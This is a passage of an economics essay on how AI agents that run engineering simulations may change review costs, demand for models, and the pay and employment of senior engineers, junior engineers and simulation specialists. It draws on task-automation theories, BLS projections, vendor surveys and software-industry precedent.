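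A firm whose liability is limited to $1 million would calculate a cost of $37,000 for the engineer and $17,500 for the agent, so it would let the agent decide the wall height even though the town would not want it to. Neither the firm's calculation nor the town's includes the practice that engineers lose when they stop building models themselves.

How much work to hand an agent between reviews depends partly on how reliable the agent is. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a series of steps that people can do by hand, do with AI and review, or automate. A simulation might have four steps: geometry, mesh, solver run and report. Suppose every review takes the same time, the agent's own time doesn't count, and after a failed review the agent repeats all the work that review covered. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, checking every step takes an average of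 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 reviews, while checking only the finished report takes 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.5. If the agent gets each step right only half the time, checking every step takes 8 reviews on average and checking only the report takes 16.

The two methods cost the same at a success rate of 63% per step, so as agents improve beyond that, delegating whole chains of work becomes cheaper than delegating single steps. This assumes that the last review catches mistakes from every step, which it often won't. For example, nobody could have seen from the bracket's stress report that the arm was 25 millimetres too short.

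### Whether clients order more models

If each project needs 36% fewer hours, engineers as a group may end up with less work or more, depending on how many additional projects clients order at the lower price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

When labour is the only cost and the price falls in line with the hours,

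total hours after the change / total hours before = *h*^(1 − *e*),

where *h* is the remaining share of hours per project and *e* is the elasticity. For *h* = 0.64:

| Elasticity | Projects ordered | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 125% | 80% |
| 1 | 156% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 195% | 125% |
| 2 | 244% | 156% |

Total hours rise only if the elasticity is above 1, meaning demand grows more than in proportion to the fall in price. Imas gives an extreme example of the opposite case in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Ten workers each become ten times as productive, customers buy no more than before, and nine workers lose their jobs.

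Demand must be more elastic to keep everyone busy when labour is only part of the price. If half of the price pays for drilling, instruments and computing, a 36% cut in hours lowers the price by only 18%, and the elasticity must be about 2.2.

Demand for engineering models probably responds to price much more in some kinds of work than in others. A town that builds a $10 million flood wall needs a flood study whatever it costs. If the study costs $100,000, making it 36% cheaper lowers the cost of the whole scheme by less than 0.4%, and hardly any town would build an extra wall because of that saving. Demand should respond more strongly where people now go without a model. Small towns could afford flood warnings, and a workshop could analyse its brackets instead of making them thicker to be safe.

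Existing clients may also want more alternatives. Teams with AI produced nearly four times as many design variants per project and handled simulation requests 2.8 times faster, according to a survey of engineering leaders reported in Digital Engineering 24/7's *Survey* (2026). SimScale, which ran the survey, sells simulation software and benefits from figures like these. If the work per variant had also fallen by a factor of 2.8, total hours per project would have risen by about 43%. But a faster response may only mean less waiting, and engineers don't look closely at every variant that a program generates.

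Gans recounts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. This reassuring argument depends on demand. If each project takes the hours the formula gives, clients would have to order ten times as many projects to keep the same number of engineers fully employed.

### When the remaining tasks gain value

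A firm can also use the saved time to do the same projects better. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so the quality of each task affects the value of all the others, and one very bad task ruins the result. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. For example, an accurate flood model is worth little if nobody noticed that a culvert was blocked.

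Imas works through a simple version in which a task's quality is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. Say an engineer has 40 hours for a flood study with five tasks: visiting the site, agreeing on the aims with the council, building the model, calibrating it, and explaining the result. The engineer spends 8 hours on each. If an agent takes over building and calibrating the model, the engineer has 13.3 hours for each of the other three tasks. The quality of each rises by a factor of 1.67, and the product of the three qualities rises by a factor of 1.67³, or about 4.6.

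The study as a whole can therefore improve even if the agent does its two tasks worse than the engineer did. With *k* of *n* tasks automated, it improves if

agent's quality / engineer's earlier quality > (1 − *k*/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

For two tasks out of five, the threshold is 0.6^1.5, or 46%. That seems far too low, because a flood model half as good as before could be useless, and an engineer who spends 67% longer talking to the council won't do it 67% better. If quality grows only with the square root of the time, the threshold rises to 68%. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. A better model makes another hour at the site more valuable, and a firm can afford to pay more to somebody who spends that hour well.

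The same logic works against people whose jobs consist of few tasks. Imas points out that introducing an agent costs a firm about the same whether or not the job has other tasks left, but the firm saves the whole salary only when it automates the last task. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs that are already nearly automated. Gans adds that the effect on pay becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible option, because the firm can then do without the worker.

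### When the job becomes harder or easier to enter

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, examine who can do a job after automation removes some of its tasks. If the routine tasks go, the remaining work takes more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. Removing the expert tasks lets more people do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

They tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found the predicted pattern. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but for accounting clerks it was mostly the easier part of the job, and for inventory clerks the harder part:

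| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example in an MIT Sloan article. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of the streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

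The evidence is broad, but it covers ordinary software and machines rather than agents. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because productivity rose until clients needed no more of their work. In that case, low elasticity would explain the lost jobs, rather than the higher expertise requirement. Their predictions also depend on the assumption that whoever holds a job must do all of its remaining tasks. A firm that can split those tasks between two people, or drop some of them, may get a different result.

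### Senior engineers, junior engineers and simulation specialists

The two theories agree about senior engineers and disagree about the others:

| | Tasks that multiply | Expertise needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineers | More time for decisions and site knowledge, higher pay | Routine part goes, so higher pay for fewer qualified people |
| Junior engineers | Gains for varied jobs, risk for narrow ones | Depends on which part of the job goes |
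| Simulation specialists | Gains until an agent can do nearly everything, then possible loss of the job | Expert part goes, so more people run simulations for lower pay |

Senior engineers already spend much of the week on the tasks that people will still do. Both theories predict higher pay for senior engineers, but there may still be fewer of them, because one who no longer builds models can supervise more projects, and clients may not order enough extra work to fill the time.

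The effect on junior engineers is harder to predict because their jobs differ so much. One beginner may run simulations all day, while another visits the site in the morning and calibrates a model in the afternoon. An agent can do most of the first beginner's work but makes the second more productive. Under the expertise theory, the effect also depends on which tasks agents take over. If agents take over the hard part of entry-level work, such as getting an unfamiliar solver to run, people with less training could do the rest, and firms would hire more of them at lower pay. If agents take over the simple calculations and leave the checking, firms will want the few beginners who can already judge a model.

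The second outcome seems more likely for work that ends in a sealed document, since somebody who knows what to look for has to find the agent's errors. Adonis da Silva, a forecaster on the prediction platform Metaculus, likewise writes that large companies may need fewer juniors for calculation checks, drafting, CAD and simulations, but will probably still need seniors for accountability and knowledge of the site. Another forecaster there, Ľuboš Saloky, thinks demand for new products and infrastructure could offset the effect of AI. These are two individuals' opinions, though both name the factors that matter in the theories.

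The prospects of simulation specialists depend largely on whether employers value their skill with a solver or their judgement about the physics. Agents have become good at operating solvers, and vendors are selling that ability to non-specialists. NAFEMS's *SimScale opens Engineering AI agent to its global community* announces an agent for more than 900,000 engineers, designers and students that runs a simulation from geometry clean-up to the final report. The announcement presents this as making specialist work routine. If that is right, many more people will run simulations, and specialists will earn less for knowing how to operate the software.

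Specialists valued for their judgement are in a position closer to a senior engineer's. If a company had a hundred designers all running simulations through agents, it would have far more models to check than it has now, although it might check them with code.

Firms can also change which tasks belong to each job. Gans describes a hospital where AI starts reading images that radiologists used to read. The hospital could broaden the radiologists' job to include supervising the AI, or it could leave them the task of talking to other doctors and hire a specialist to supervise the AI. An engineering company could likewise have design engineers check their own agents or set up a separate group of model checkers. Statistics based on the old job titles would miss much of this change, and payroll records would not show when an engineer works the same hours on different tasks.

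### Employment, pay and use of AI

Official US figures show well-paid occupations that the government expects to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the following numbers in March 2026, in *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026):

| Occupation | Jobs, 2024 | Projected change, 2024–34 | Median annual pay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineers | 368,900 | +5.0% | $99,590 |
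| Industrial engineers | 351,100 | +11.0% | $101,140 |
| Mechanical engineers | 293,100 | +9.1% | $102,320 |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 287,900 | +6.9% | $118,780 |
| Aerospace engineers | 71,600 | +6.1% | $134,830 |
| Chemical engineers | 21,600 | +2.6% | $121,860 |
| Nuclear engineers | 15,400 | −1.1% | $127,520 |

The BLS projects that combined employment in the 16 engineering occupations on its list will grow 7.3%, from 1.63 million jobs in 2024 to 1.75 million in 2034, compared with 3.1% for all occupations.

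These projections are weak evidence about agents because they assume that technology advances at its historical pace. In *Employment Projections* (2026), its release for 2025 to 2035, BLS says that it has no data on how AI would change productivity in different industries, and that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past. BLS also notes that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers need time to work out how to use it.

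The demand formula shows that the employment projection depends heavily on the elasticity. If all these engineers spent 40% of their hours on modelling, modelling became ten times faster, and the elasticity was 0.5, hours would fall by 20% and the projected growth of 7.3% would become a decline of 14%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would grow by 34%. Both results exaggerate the effect, because many engineers spend much less than 40% of their time on modelling.

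Figures on jobs already lost or created are not much more informative. The Daily Herald reports BLS data on 18 occupations highly exposed to AI. Among these, sales engineers, who advise customers on technical products, had the third-largest fall in jobs, 13.2% between May 2022 and May 2025. Most agents that can run a simulation unaided appeared after that period, and sales engineers do little modelling, so the decline must have other causes, which may include other uses of AI.

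Vacancies would probably change before total employment does. BLS expects about 186,500 openings a year in architecture and engineering, a group that includes drafters and technicians. In the same projection, engineers' jobs grow by only about 12,000 a year, so most of the openings must come from people retiring or changing occupation. A company could therefore hire far fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and the effect on total employment would take years to appear. The openings figure is a projection rather than a count of advertised jobs, and it doesn't separate beginners from experienced engineers.

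BLS has also begun to rank occupations by their exposure to AI. According to TechInformed, it combined three estimates of what AI could do in each occupation with records of how people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot, and placed 206 occupations in the highest group. Occupations rank higher when AI can help with more of their tasks, but the ranking does not predict which jobs will disappear. Under the theories above, a simulation specialist and a senior engineer could have the same exposure but opposite job prospects.

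Engineering companies still seem to be at an early stage of adopting AI. The main figures come from SimScale, which polled 350 senior engineering leaders at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. About one in twenty, or roughly 18 respondents, were scaling AI. SimScale's *State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes meaningful but uneven progress since the year before. In the 2025 survey, 93% of leaders expected AI to raise productivity, but only 3% reported very high gains, according to ITPro's *Engineering firms see little productivity benefit from use of AI*. The most common obstacle, cited by 55%, was data locked in separate systems.

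A vendor has reason to show both that AI works and that most companies still need help with it. The poll also leaves out small consultancies like the one a town might hire for a flood study. Even so, if only a few large companies use AI widely, agents could not yet have much effect on national employment figures in either direction.

### Software as the nearest precedent

Programmers are a few years ahead of engineers in using agents. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and that each engineer's output of code had grown 45-fold. The 45-fold figure measures the amount of code, though the headline calls it productivity. Agents may write longer programs than people would, and cheap code leads people to order programs that nobody would have paid for before.

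Google's experience suggests that the gain in finished work is much smaller. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in AI research and development as a whole. Agents had automated some parts of the work, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The speed-up formula helps reconcile the two reports. If writing code takes 30% of the hours in a research project and becomes 45 times faster, the project still needs 71% of its original hours. Additional review could use up a good part of the saving. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team at Anthropic, said in June that coding was no longer the bottleneck (Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, names review as the next bottleneck.

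This may be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one is more recent than the October report. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), so agents there are doing more than the coding.

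It is not yet clear how the precedent will turn out for jobs. BLS projects that employment in computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3% from 2025 to 2035, about twice the average, but like its projection for engineers, this one assumes ordinary technical progress.

Agents should save a smaller share of the hours in engineering than in software, because more of an engineering project takes place outside the computer and a mistake in a wall is harder to correct than one in a program. But companies seem to find uses for almost any amount of additional software, while a town needs only one flood wall. Where demand is limited in this way, even a modest saving in hours could eliminate more jobs than a large one has in software.
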